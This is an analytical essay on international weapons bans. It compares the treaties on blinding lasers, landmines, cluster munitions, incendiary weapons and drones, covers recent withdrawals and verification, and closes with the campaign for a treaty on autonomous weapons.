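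But what the inspectors learn could also help A in a war. To keep B honest at the higher detection rate, A has to let B have at least 7.5 of the 10 points saved, which leaves A with 62.5 at most. If the inspectors' knowledge raises what A could get from a war from 60 points to 61, A still prefers the deal. If it raises that to 65, A does better by attacking, so B has good reason to keep the inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide.

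Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. As a result, other governments could not be sure that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count as they were being built.

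The example also suggests why states could ban mines with so little verification. If G is 15 instead of 40, the expected gain from cheating falls to 0.9 points. That is less than the expected loss, which is 1.8 even when A has no chance of noticing an attempt before it succeeds. A country that hid a few thousand mines would gain little, at least if the Red Cross study was right about their military value.

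This explanation works less well for cluster munitions, which made up a large part of some members' artillery ammunition. The more important reason there is probably that most members do not expect to fight each other, so Norway loses little if Britain secretly keeps some shells. The states that members do fear, above all Russia, never joined, so no inspection clause would have applied to them.

### Telling military from civilian uses

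The severity of this problem also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 kinds of military technology on two points. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a satellite with a net for collecting debris looks much like one built to capture other satellites. Besides appearance, the paper considers how the military version is developed and deployed, and how quickly a civilian version could be converted to military use.

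The second point is integration, or how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors see little else when they check a rare technology, but in a shipyard they may learn about every vessel under construction, including merchant ships.

Long-range missiles are easy to identify and have few uses, so limits on them are comparatively easy to check. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is specialised enough for governments to tolerate inspectors. Aircraft and warships are widely used, but they are recognisable, so states can often monitor them from outside. The technologies that are hardest to limit are both widely used and hard to sort into civilian and military. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and put drones, cyber weapons and space technology in it. Agreements failed over almost every technology in this group.

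By these criteria, anti-personnel mines should be fairly easy to control, since they have a narrow purpose and no ordinary civilian use. Blinding lasers should be much harder, because armies and industry use lasers for many other things, and a blinding laser may differ from a range finder mainly in what its designers intended. States were still able to ban blinding lasers, partly because they gave up on verification. The theory explains why states struggle to check a limit, and it allows for other factors that help decide whether they agree on one.

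Drones fit the theory better, but they are weak evidence for it because governments had other reasons not to ban them, and nobody got as far as arguing over inspections. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (summarised by New Books Network, 2026), turns from technology to politics and argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or during unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

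### Stocks, production and trade

The destruction of stockpiles is the clearest effect of the two bans. By the Harvard clinic's count, 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Members of the cluster munitions treaty have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. They had finished destroying their reported stockpiles by their 2026 review, according to a working paper of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026). Six members keep small numbers of munitions for training and research, and Germany keeps the most, with 50.

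These totals come from governments' own reports and include old weapons that armies would have scrapped eventually. Even so, an army that has destroyed its stock cannot go back to using the weapons as soon as a war starts, because it first has to buy or build replacements.

Monitors have also found no confirmed case of a member of the cluster munitions treaty using, making or transferring the weapons since joining. The bans have affected trade by non-members too. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the Mine Ban Treaty with a drop in production and "the virtual end to transfers". Before the cluster munitions ban, at least 15 countries had supplied more than 50 types of cluster munitions to at least 60 others.

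The monitor found signs of new cluster munitions manufacturing in nine countries outside the treaty in 2025 and 2026, including China, India, Russia and South Korea. Poland and Romania were also among them, so the ban has not made the weapon unacceptable everywhere even within the European Union.

Clearing land is slower. According to the charity Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), clearance teams cleared 163 square kilometres of mined land and destroyed 115,000 mines in 2025. The total area they released as safe was smaller than in 2024.

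### Whether the bans influenced non-members

The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty can change how powerful states behave even when they refuse to join it. His two main cases are the mine ban treaty and the International Criminal Court. In his account, the mine ban treaty changed what governments generally regarded as normal, so states outside it began to limit their use of mines, avoid exporting them and explain themselves when criticised.

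American conduct supports Bower up to a point. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and stopped making them in 1997. As far as is publicly known, it has used them only once since the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002. It did this without being bound by the treaty, while spending more on its armed forces than any other country.

Still, the export ban came five years before the treaty, so it can only be evidence of the campaign's influence, not the treaty's. American forces also had little need for defensive minefields during much of this period, because they were attacking from the air or advancing quickly. The best test of Bower's argument is whether governments hold back when they badly want the weapon, and since 2022 they often have not.

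Votes at the UN are weaker evidence, because a government can cast one without giving anything up. In December 2025, 138 states supported the yearly resolution in favour of the cluster munitions treaty, including 25 that were not parties to it. Only the United States and Russia voted against it, the United States for the first time since the resolution was introduced in 2015. The US government evidently no longer saw much advantage in appearing sympathetic to the treaty.

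### What the casualty figures measure

*Landmine Monitor 2026* recorded at least 6,929 casualties in 2025 from mines and explosive remnants, which are munitions that failed to explode or that armies left behind. This was 10% more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020 (MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026). *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026* counted at least 1,063 victims of cluster munitions in 2025, the third-highest figure since the count began in 2010, according to B.T.'s Danish news report *Flere end 1000 er blevet dræbt eller såret af klyngebomber i 2025* (2026). The highest was 1,172, in 2022.

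The two totals overlap because the first includes people hurt by leftover bomblets, who made up 117 of the 1,063. The first also includes victims of grenades and artillery shells, which no treaty bans. For 2024, MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) attributes 1,540 of roughly 6,300 casualties to factory-made anti-personnel mines and 2,077 to improvised ones. The ban covers improvised mines, but the armed groups that make most of them cannot join a treaty between states.

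The figures also depend on who counts and when. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. By November the figure was 1,891 because researchers had found more records for the same year, so the rise is not evidence of how many mines anyone laid in between. Percentages can also mislead. B.T. reports that about two fifths of the cluster munition victims were children, while Handicap International reports at least 34 children and very limited data on age. Both can be right only if the two-fifths figure refers to the few victims whose ages were recorded.

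Even a perfect count would be hard to interpret. Syria recorded 1,602 casualties in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, because the fighting eased after the Assad government fell and civilians going home walked into areas that were already mined. Most of the cluster munition victims, 946 of them, were hurt in attacks in Ukraine and Myanmar, neither of which belongs to the treaty banning these weapons. Their injuries show that the ban covers too few countries, which is a serious failing, but they don't show that its members ignored it.

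Casualty totals also cannot show how many people would have been hurt without the treaties. The destroyed stocks give some idea, since Ukraine's European allies might otherwise have had large numbers of cluster shells to use or give away. The number of deaths would have depended on where armies fired the shells.

### Blinding lasers since 1995

No army is publicly known to have used a laser designed to blind people permanently since the protocol was adopted. The disputes have been about weaker beams. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some coast guard crew members with a green laser. China denied both accusations.

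China accepted the laser protocol in 1998, but neither incident shows that it broke the rules. The main ban does not cover temporary blindness, and no one can tell from the injuries what the lasers were designed to do. The duty to take precautions against permanent blindness might be relevant, but the protocol gave the Philippines no way to demand an explanation or see the device. The protocol's record is therefore good as far as anyone can tell, but a secret stockpile would probably go undetected.

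The protocol has also faced less pressure than the other bans. Armies can fight without blinding lasers, and the war in Ukraine has given them no new reason to want such weapons, though it did give several governments a reason to want mines.

### The departures

| State | Treaty | Step | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | Withdrawal | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mines | Withdrawal | 27 December 2025 |
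| Finland | Mines | Withdrawal | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mines | Withdrawal | 20 February 2026 |
| Ukraine | Mines | Suspension, announced in mid-2025 | Disputed |

Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the cluster munitions treaty (Brussels Signal, *Lithuania officially pulls out of international convention banning cluster bombs*, 2025). The government notified the UN that September. The other members asked it to reconsider, but it left when the six-month notice period ended. According to the ICRC, no state had renounced a global humanitarian treaty before. In its September 2025 statement *Cluster Munitions*, Human Rights Watch counted at least 47 countries that had condemned the decision.

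The three Baltic states and Poland announced in March 2025 that they wanted to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland followed in April. Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025) gives the dates their notices took effect. All five cited the threat from Russia, or in their own words the "security situation in our region". Their armies are small compared with Russia's, and they revived the 1990s argument that mines delay an attacker until help arrives. This time they could point to nearby Ukraine, where dense Russian minefields had helped to stop the Ukrainian counter-offensive of 2023.

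Opponents can reply that the treaty never banned anti-tank mines, which accounted for much of those minefields' effect. This is a fair point, though anti-tank mines are easier to clear without anti-personnel mines around them. Their other main argument is that a country that mines its own border endangers its own people. Counter-IED Report's *Lithuania’s departure from the Convention on Cluster Munition* argues similarly that cluster munitions may leave Lithuanians less safe. The size of the danger depends on whether these governments fence and record their minefields and on whether war comes, and a government that expects invasion may accept the risk.

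The Harvard clinic's guide advises campaigners to argue that a ban keeps the weapon out of an enemy's arsenal. That argument is weak in Lithuania and Finland, because Russia never accepted the mine ban. Stronger verification would not have kept the two countries in the treaty either, because Russia was using mines openly and they were not worried about hidden ones.

Their departure was lawful, but it weakens the claim that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", because the governments left just when they thought they might need the weapon. So far, however, only countries in one region have withdrawn, and Lebanon has recently joined the treaty.

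### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not take the same route, because a member at war stays bound until the war ends. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) describes Ukraine's announcement of 29 June 2025 as a withdrawal, and cites military analysts who thought it could help slow Russian advances. In July, however, Ukraine notified the UN of a suspension, which the treaty does not mention.

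The International Campaign to Ban Landmines says that suspension is "not permitted under the treaty", according to Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges*. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls both Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty and its use of mines grave breaches. The treaty's negotiators foresaw war, and wrote the withdrawal clause to stop a member from leaving in the middle of one. This weakens a defence that Ukraine's supporters could draw from the general law of treaties, which in rare cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. That rule is meant for changes that the parties did not foresee.

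Ukraine has a stronger moral case than a legal one, because it gave up a weapon that its invader kept and is fighting for its survival on its own land. But if the other treaty members accept this as an excuse, every government at war can claim it, since nearly every government believes its wars are necessary. The members have criticised Ukraine but have not used the treaty's investigation procedure, which would add little because the facts are hardly in dispute.

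### American policy and transfers

American policy on mines has changed with almost every president. Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. But in November 2024 Biden approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was still bound by the treaty at the time and had not claimed to suspend it. American officials said that the mines would become inert when their batteries ran down, and that Ukraine had promised not to lay them in populated areas. The treaty makes no exception for mines that become inert. Human Rights Watch records that campaigners protested against the decision a few days later at the treaty members' review conference in Cambodia. In December 2025 the second Trump administration went further by ordering a more permissive policy on America's own use of mines.

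The United States also sent Ukraine cluster munitions, at first because ordinary artillery shells were running short. Particle News' *New Monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions* (2025), a summary of that year's monitor report, counts at least seven transfers between July 2023 and October 2024. Neither country is a party to the cluster munitions treaty, so the deliveries did not violate it. Some apparently passed through Germany, which is a party.

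In September 2025 the United States signed a three-year contract under which Israel is to make cluster munitions for it. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions now in Turkey. Human Rights Watch (2026) says Turkey has also disclosed transfer plans. Campaigners learned the details from the *Congressional Record*, because American law requires the government to notify Congress of such deals.

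The plan involves private companies from Turkey, the United States and Bulgaria. As a member of the treaty, Bulgaria must prevent people under its jurisdiction from transferring cluster munitions or helping others to do so. The clause on joint military operations gives it little legal protection, because a commercial delivery is not a military operation. If the Bulgarian company takes part and its government allows it, this will probably be the first confirmed transfer through a member country.

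## Which explanation fits the five outcomes

The recent departures from the bans suggest that governments give up weapons they don't need and want them back once they need them, which would explain the whole record. There are three other explanations. Campaigners may have changed what governments were willing to defend, or the result may have depended on which states worked together and under what voting rules. The third, which arms control specialists often add, is that states can only agree on limits they can check.

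### Six attributes of a weapon

Watts thinks a weapon's own characteristics strongly influence whether states will restrict it. He reviewed the rules on weapons from poison to nuclear bombs and identified six characteristics that matter. He calls weapons "regulation-tolerant" if governments tend to accept limits on them and "regulation-resistant" if governments tend to oppose limits.

- Effectiveness means how far a weapon helps an army impose its will. It includes access, the ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot, and dominance, the ability to decide a battle or a war. Governments rarely give up effective weapons.
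- Novelty means how little a weapon resembles earlier ones. Officers readily accept an improved version of something familiar and are warier of a weapon with no ancestor. The record is mixed, though. Governments soon restricted gas and bombing from balloons, but they resisted limits on submarines.
- Deployment means how widely armies have bought a weapon and built it into their operations. Wide deployment makes a ban difficult, but governments sometimes still accept limits on use.
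- Medical compatibility means whether military hospitals can treat the wounds by their usual methods. If they can, states are less likely to agree on a rule.
- Disruptiveness means how far a weapon threatens the existing military or social order. The powerful have often tried to ban such weapons and have nearly always failed, so Watts counts disruptiveness as a sign of resistance.
- Notoriety means how strongly the public condemns a weapon. States restrict notorious weapons more easily.

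Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than a weapon's technical features, and that states may refuse to ban a weapon but accept limits on its use. He suggests that effectiveness may be the most important attribute on his list, but doesn't weight the others.

### The five weapons scored

The scores below apply Watts's definitions, but he does not score weapons himself. They cover each weapon at the time states decided how to treat it. For drones, where the scores use the situation around 2010, that was when critics had their best chance of getting a rule adopted.

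| Attribute | Blinding lasers (1995) | Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Cluster munitions (2008) | Incendiary weapons (1980) | Armed drones (about 2010) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Tolerant: reached no target that other weapons could not | Mixed: delayed attackers but decided no war | Resistant: hit wide areas and moving targets with few flights | Resistant: reached into bunkers and caves | Resistant: reached remote targets without risking pilots |
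| Novelty | Mixed: no familiar ancestor, but states resisted a rule for two decades | Resistant: in use since the American Civil War | Resistant: an early form dates from 1840 | Resistant: armies had used fire since antiquity | Resistant: an aircraft with an ordinary missile |
| Deployment | Tolerant: hardly any in service | Resistant: nearly every army had them | Resistant: large stocks in many armies | Resistant: heavy use from the 1940s to the 1970s | Mixed: few users, but central to American strikes |
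| Medical compatibility | Tolerant: no treatment restores sight | Resistant: terrible wounds, but surgeons knew how to treat them | Resistant: blast and fragment wounds | Mixed: treatable burns, but only with long intensive care | Resistant: ordinary missile wounds |
| Disruptiveness | Mixed: a future threat to armies that relied on optics | Tolerant: helped defenders without upsetting the military order | Tolerant: mostly strengthened armies that were already strong | Tolerant: long part of ordinary tactics | Mixed: changed where a state could kill, but the strongest power led |
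| Notoriety | Mixed: little known before 1995 | Tolerant: a worldwide campaign | Tolerant: an outcry after the war in Lebanon | Tolerant: napalm was infamous | Mixed: the strikes were infamous, the aircraft less so |

The scores fit the outcomes well at the extremes. States, including the major powers, agreed to ban blinding lasers, which have no "resistant" score. They never agreed on a treaty for armed drones, which have no "tolerant" score.

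The scores don't explain the middle cases. Mines and incendiary weapons have the same totals, but states banned only mines. Cluster munitions score worse than incendiary weapons on medical compatibility and the same on everything else, so no choice of weights can explain why cluster munitions got the stricter treaty. Changing a score could explain it. Some American officers complained about cluster munitions after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and anyone who trusts them could mark the weapon's effectiveness as "mixed". But people who already know the outcomes can always find such a change, so a good fit would not prove much either.

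Notoriety also differs from the other attributes because campaigners can change a weapon's reputation but not its range. Watts accepts this, and says that patient lobbying made states willing to regulate mines despite their wide deployment. His model therefore includes part of the rival explanation, namely that framing changes what governments will defend.

### Whether states only give up what they do not need

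Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times onwards and, like Watts, concluded that military value matters most. The idea is old. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, quotes a 1928 book whose author noticed that the Hague peace conference had kept shrapnel, mines and torpedoes but condemned inefficient expanding bullets and "perfectly useless" balloons.

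Gas is the usual counterexample. Crootof counts it as a useful weapon that states successfully banned. Scharre and Lamberth agree that it is useful, because even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Watts thinks gas never offered enough of an advantage to count as effective. They largely agree about what gas does but disagree about how useful a weapon must be before giving it up counts as a sacrifice. Unless someone sets that threshold in advance, the explanation becomes circular, because any ban can be treated as proof that nobody needed the weapon.

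A better measure of need is how much an army loses by using a substitute. Crootof includes this among her eight traits of successful bans, and finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were both very effective and, at the time, the only means of doing a particular job. Armies that gave up blinding lasers still had rifles and could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. In 1980, armies had few ways other than fire to drive defenders out of a cave.

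A government's need for a weapon also depends on the war it expects. Norway gave up a large part of its artillery ammunition when it banned cluster munitions, which suggests that states don't ban only useless weapons. But in 2008 Norway saw little danger of having to fight for its own territory. Finland and the Baltic states left the mine treaty when they thought they might have to fight for theirs. Crootof's example of a useful weapon in decline is now weaker for a similar reason. She cited a 2014 American promise to stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines, but American policy has since loosened again.

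### Mines in Geneva and in Oslo

Comparing pairs of cases that are alike in some important respect gives a better test. In May 1996 the members of the CCW agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines, but sixteen months later governments meeting in Oslo agreed to ban them. Mines had not become less useful in the meantime, so military utility alone cannot explain the difference.

The most obvious change was in the rules, since any state could block a ban in Geneva but opponents had no veto in Oslo. But the number of states that supported a total ban also more than doubled between the spring of 1996 and June 1997. In that time the Red Cross published its study of mines, and Diana, Princess of Wales, visited an Angolan minefield in front of the international press. Canada's deadline probably accounts for some of the growth too.

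So the coalition partly determined the forum. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, opponents of mines and of cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference. They could leave because Canada and Norway offered them another forum. No government has yet done this for critics of incendiary weapons.

The move to Oslo let the other states go ahead without the strongest opponents, whose minds it didn't change. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the weaker protocol of 1996 and stayed out of the ban. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, draws on that protocol to argue that such countries are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. This is plausible, but a state can easily comply with a rule that permits most of what it wants to do. Russia accepted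 the protocol and has still laid mines on an enormous scale in Ukraine.

### Cluster munitions in the 1970s and in 2008

Governments discussed cluster munitions in the 1970s but dropped the subject, although critics had already described the dangers that led to the 2008 ban. A serious, well-described harm was therefore not enough to produce a rule.

Beyond that, the comparison proves little, because almost everything else had changed. The Cold War was over, and NATO armies had many more guided weapons and no longer expected to face columns of Soviet tanks. Campaigners had the mine treaty as a model and a forum where no state had a veto.

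Comparing 1978 with 2006 is more revealing, because Israel used American-supplied cluster munitions in Lebanon in both years. Rosert found that the 1978 scandal over these exports brought cluster munitions more press attention than any other event between 1945 and 1980. But no further events kept the story going, and it led to nothing. In 2006 a coalition of campaigners already existed, Norway was looking for a way to act, and diplomats were due to meet in Geneva within months. The 2006 attacks were also on a huge scale, so organisation may not explain the whole difference, but it helps to explain why the outrage lasted.

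Rosert's figures for the expert talks of the 1970s also suggest that sponsors matter. At first the experts gave napalm 5.8 times as much attention as cluster munitions. The ratio fell to 2.6 after Sweden's group of governments pressed for bans on both, then rose to 4.4 when the group lost interest in cluster munitions in 1976. Rosert treats attention mainly as a cause of campaigns and diplomatic pressure, and says she set aside their effect on attention. In these meetings, governments seem to have created much of the attention.

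*Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08* (Borrie, 2012) goes further and argues that theories based on rational calculation and material interests make the ban harder to understand. Norway's change of policy partly supports this view, because its shells were the same as before but its government no longer believed what it had heard about their failure rate. A defender of the military-utility explanation can reply that better substitutes had made the shells easier to give up. Both were probably true, and we cannot separate their effects using this pair of cases.

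### Lasers and incendiary weapons

Critics condemned both blinding lasers and incendiary weapons for the cruelty of the injuries, and states dealt with both in the CCW under the consensus rule. The forum therefore cannot explain why states banned the lasers but only restricted napalm. Notoriety cannot explain it either. The public knew far more about napalm than about lasers, so if public revulsion had decided how strict each rule became, states should have banned napalm.

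Military utility predicts the result correctly, because armies had more use for incendiary weapons than for blinding lasers. The laser ban also required armies to give up little, since its wording let them keep their range finders, target designators and dazzlers. Crootof notes that many successful bans are narrow in this way.

The two protocols were adopted fifteen years apart, and the end of the Cold War may have made the major powers more willing to agree. But the same conference in 1980 restricted incendiary weapons, which were notorious but which armies wanted, and banned fragments invisible to X-rays, an obscure weapon that nobody wanted. This comparison is the best evidence for the military-utility explanation because the delegates and the timing were the same.

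States may find a weapon easy to ban because it is useless or because it is new. Neither blinding lasers nor weapons with fragments invisible to X-rays were in wide service, and an army that has not yet bought a weapon has no stocks to destroy and few officers trained to rely on it. We cannot tell from these two cases which reason matters more, so they do not show that low utility alone was responsible for the bans.

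### Mines and drones

Anti-personnel mines and armed drones were both in regular use when critics objected to them, and both had victims whom journalists could interview. Defenders of each argued that the weapon was lawful and that some of its users were irresponsible. States still banned mines, so regular use does not by itself rule out a ban.

The argument about irresponsible users was much weaker for mines than for drones, because nobody aims a mine. This made it easier to present the mine itself as indiscriminate. Drones were also more useful militarily, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether framing or military utility protected them.

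Older attempts to restrict vehicles for weapons suggest that whether a ban held depended largely on military usefulness. In 1899 states banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify it, and it did not stop bombing from aeroplanes. Watts points out that governments then stopped trying to restrict aircraft and tried to limit their targets instead. They were unwilling to give up a machine that could carry weapons to places no army could reach before.

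Mines and drones also differed in who owned them. Nearly every army had mines, so a coalition of middle-sized states could destroy millions of them without American help, but few countries had used armed drones by 2010. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is easier when only a few states have to agree, which is true if those states are willing. Leaving the consensus forum had worked for mines, but around 2010 a drone treaty without the United States would have stopped hardly any strikes, so critics of drones would have gained very little by leaving.

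### Why verification does not separate these cases

Verification does not explain why states agreed to ban some weapons and not others, because the banned weapons did not have better checks. The laser ban has no provisions for checking compliance, and neither does the weaker protocol on incendiary weapons. Treaties with better checks have not had better results either. As far as anyone knows, states have kept the laser ban, while five have left the Mine Ban Treaty, which has the most developed procedure for investigating suspected breaches.

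Verification affected how much states gave up. Objections to checks helped keep production out of the laser ban, but those objections led no government to refuse a ban on using these lasers.

According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, mines and blinding lasers are fairly easy to define, and investigators can readily prove their use afterwards. That is true of mines, but the unresolved accusations against China show that the use of lasers can be harder to prove.

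None of the five weapons could win a major war on its own, so a country that cheated would gain little. With nuclear weapons, it could be a disaster for everyone else if even one country cheated successfully. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that verification made a visible difference in nuclear agreements over the last half-century. For each of three kinds of treaty, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, while weaker earlier systems had significant ones.

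Biological weapons show the risk of doing without such a system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as its example of how hard verification can be. The convention has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining it.

Whether a state can hide a weapon matters, as well as how powerful the weapon is. In 1922 the main naval powers signed a treaty limiting their battleships, which most admirals then thought decisive, even though it had no provision for verification. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that each power expected to see for itself what its rivals were building. They conclude that arms control does not generally need formal inspections, but may need them for weapons that a state can develop in secret.

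Verification would therefore probably distinguish successful bans from failed ones among weapons that are both decisive and easy to hide. Even for these weapons, verification would not be enough for a ban, since the United States and Russia accepted inspections of nuclear arsenals that neither intended to give up. The good record of strong inspections may also somewhat overstate their effect, because a government that lets inspectors in has often already decided to comply.

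### How far five cases can take us

No single explanation fits all five outcomes. Military utility best explains how strict a rule the main users of a weapon would accept. It doesn't explain why cluster munitions weren't banned until 2008, or why states that had just restricted mines went on to ban them. To explain both, we need the campaigners, the governments that led the push for the bans, and a forum in which opponents had no veto.

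Five cases are too few to establish this firmly, especially with six attributes and four explanations to choose from. The five are also well known, mostly because people campaigned about them. The CCW's members have discussed fuel-air explosives, small-calibre bullets and flechettes (small metal darts) without agreeing on a rule for any of them. A proper test would include these weapons and others that never reached a conference.

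The cases also influenced one another, so the bans on mines and cluster munitions are not independent pieces of evidence. According to HSFK's project page, Rosert found that the rules on napalm and mines may have delayed the rule on cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth think the mine treaty probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible. Both could be right if the mine campaign first took up the available attention and then left behind experienced campaigners and a treaty text to copy.

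The causes are also hard to separate. The Red Cross commissioned its study of mines after deciding to support a ban, and the study then changed what officials believed about the weapon's usefulness. It is hard to say whether a minister who read it and agreed to a ban was responding to military utility or to the campaign. Predictions made in advance would be more convincing than explanations fitted afterwards, and Watts has made one. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his six attributes to those weapons and thought states unlikely to agree soon on a specific rule that would win meaningful ratification. States have still not agreed on one ten years later, though other explanations would also have led us to expect this.

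The biggest difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Crootof argues that it is hard to call a ban successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out of it. By that standard only the laser ban clearly succeeded, and military utility explains most of the record, because the major powers gave up the weapon they needed least. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, instead emphasises how quickly the mine and cluster munition bans spread despite opposition from the United States, Russia and China. The coalition and the forum matter much more for explaining how most of the world's governments came to renounce a weapon. Both standards are reasonable, but a country bordering Russia has good reason to prefer Crootof's, because Russia has not joined either ban.

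## Autonomous weapons and the attempt to repeat earlier bans

Some of the activists who launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 had already helped to ban mines or cluster munitions, and the campaign relied on what had worked before. It argued that a machine could not tell civilians from soldiers and asked the CCW's members for a treaty banning the weapon. Thirteen years later, most of the world's governments say they want a treaty, but formal negotiations have not begun.

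### Why campaigners looked to lasers and mines

Blinding lasers were the obvious precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons because states banned them before armies had fielded them widely. In 2013 many officials still thought of autonomous weapons as a future problem. The laser protocol showed that the CCW could ban a weapon at that early stage, and that the largest military powers might accept the ban.

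Campaigners could call autonomous weapons indiscriminate, as they had landmines, because the user of either weapon may not know whom it will kill. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the user activates it, based on what its sensors detect. The landmine campaign had also shown that if talks in the CCW failed, states could negotiate a treaty outside it.

### A function that many weapons can have

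An expert can identify a mine or a bomblet by examining it, but autonomy depends on how a weapon operates, and the same weapon may operate autonomously on one mission and not on the next. Suppose a drone sends video to an operator who approves every target. A software update then lets the operator tell the drone to patrol a stretch of road for three hours and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. In this new mode the drone is an autonomous weapon system, even though the aircraft and the warhead haven't changed.

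Some weapons have operated autonomously for decades. Ships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would react too slowly, and many of these guns use no AI. The Israeli Harpy drone circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. Few governments want to give up missile defences, so a ban on autonomous weapons as a category would need exceptions from the start.

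### The dispute over the laser precedent

Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that the ban on blinding lasers was a poor precedent for autonomous weapons. Under her broad definition, armies already had autonomous weapons, and hardly anyone objected. This made it difficult to claim that the weapons were unlawful in themselves. It also made a ban unlikely, because states would not give up lawful weapons that did some jobs better than anything else. Blinding lasers, by contrast, were not widely deployed and were not hard to replace. Crootof wanted states to regulate autonomous weapons soon, without waiting for a ban.

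Human Rights Watch took the opposite view the same year. It noted that opponents of the laser ban had also called the weapon speculative and said that existing law was enough. They had also feared that a ban would restrict useful lasers, but the negotiators banned one kind of laser and still allowed range finders. Human Rights Watch thought states could likewise ban weapons that attack without meaningful human control and keep other military uses of autonomy.

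Crootof had the stronger argument. The negotiators of the laser ban could prohibit a single effect, permanent blindness, that armies could do without. But armies want autonomy itself, because an autonomous weapon reacts faster than a person and can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link. Human Rights Watch was right that a ban is easier before armies depend on a weapon, but for autonomous weapons much of that time has passed.

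### Rosert and Sauer's comparison

In 2020 Elvira Rosert, who had earlier compared napalm with cluster munitions, and Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, asked whether the campaign against autonomous weapons had chosen the right strategy. They compared it with the earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines on three points: how campaigners described the issue, which actors they won over, and which institution they worked through.

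| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | An injury everyone can imagine, condemned as unnecessary suffering | Photographs and hospital data on lost limbs, condemned under the principle of distinction | No typical injury or image, and no clear breach of either principle |
| Actors | Sweden and France pressed for a rule; the Red Cross persuaded officials with expert evidence | More than a thousand organisations, with Canada leading the governments | 160 organisations and thousands of AI experts, but only 30 CCW members in favour of a ban and no leading state |
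| Institution | The CCW, by consensus | The CCW, then a forum where two thirds could decide | The CCW, with a mandate only to discuss |

The campaign had recruited organisations and experts successfully, but Rosert and Sauer thought its main weakness was how it described the issue. The phrase "killer robots" attracted reporters, who often illustrated their articles with the Terminator, but it made the weapons sound like science fiction. This let opponents call the talks premature. The same impression had delayed a rule on lasers in the 1970s.

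The campaign also had no established rule that it could extend to autonomous weapons. These weapons need not cause unnecessary suffering, and some may be able to distinguish soldiers from civilians. They conflict most clearly with meaningful human control, the idea that people must make the important decisions in an attack, but this was not yet a legal rule.

Rosert and Sauer also advised against leaving the CCW at that time. Research on how norms spread suggests that a new norm needs the support of about a third of all states, including influential ones. Thirty states favoured a ban in 2020, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Norway and Canada, which had led earlier campaigns, were fairly quiet.

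Armies now use autonomous weapons in Ukraine. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) cites reports of civilian deaths linked to these weapons and puts the number of countries in favour of a treaty at 130. But an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a remotely piloted one, and the two aircraft may look identical, so campaigners still lack an image or injury unique to autonomous weapons.

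### What happens when targeting improves

The case for banning autonomous weapons as indiscriminate depends on how accurately they identify targets. Suppose human drone crews misidentify six targets in every hundred and an autonomous drone misidentifies ten. Campaigners can fairly say the autonomous drone puts more civilians in danger. But if the next model misidentifies only three, the same argument supports using it, and a government that refuses seems to be accepting more civilian deaths.

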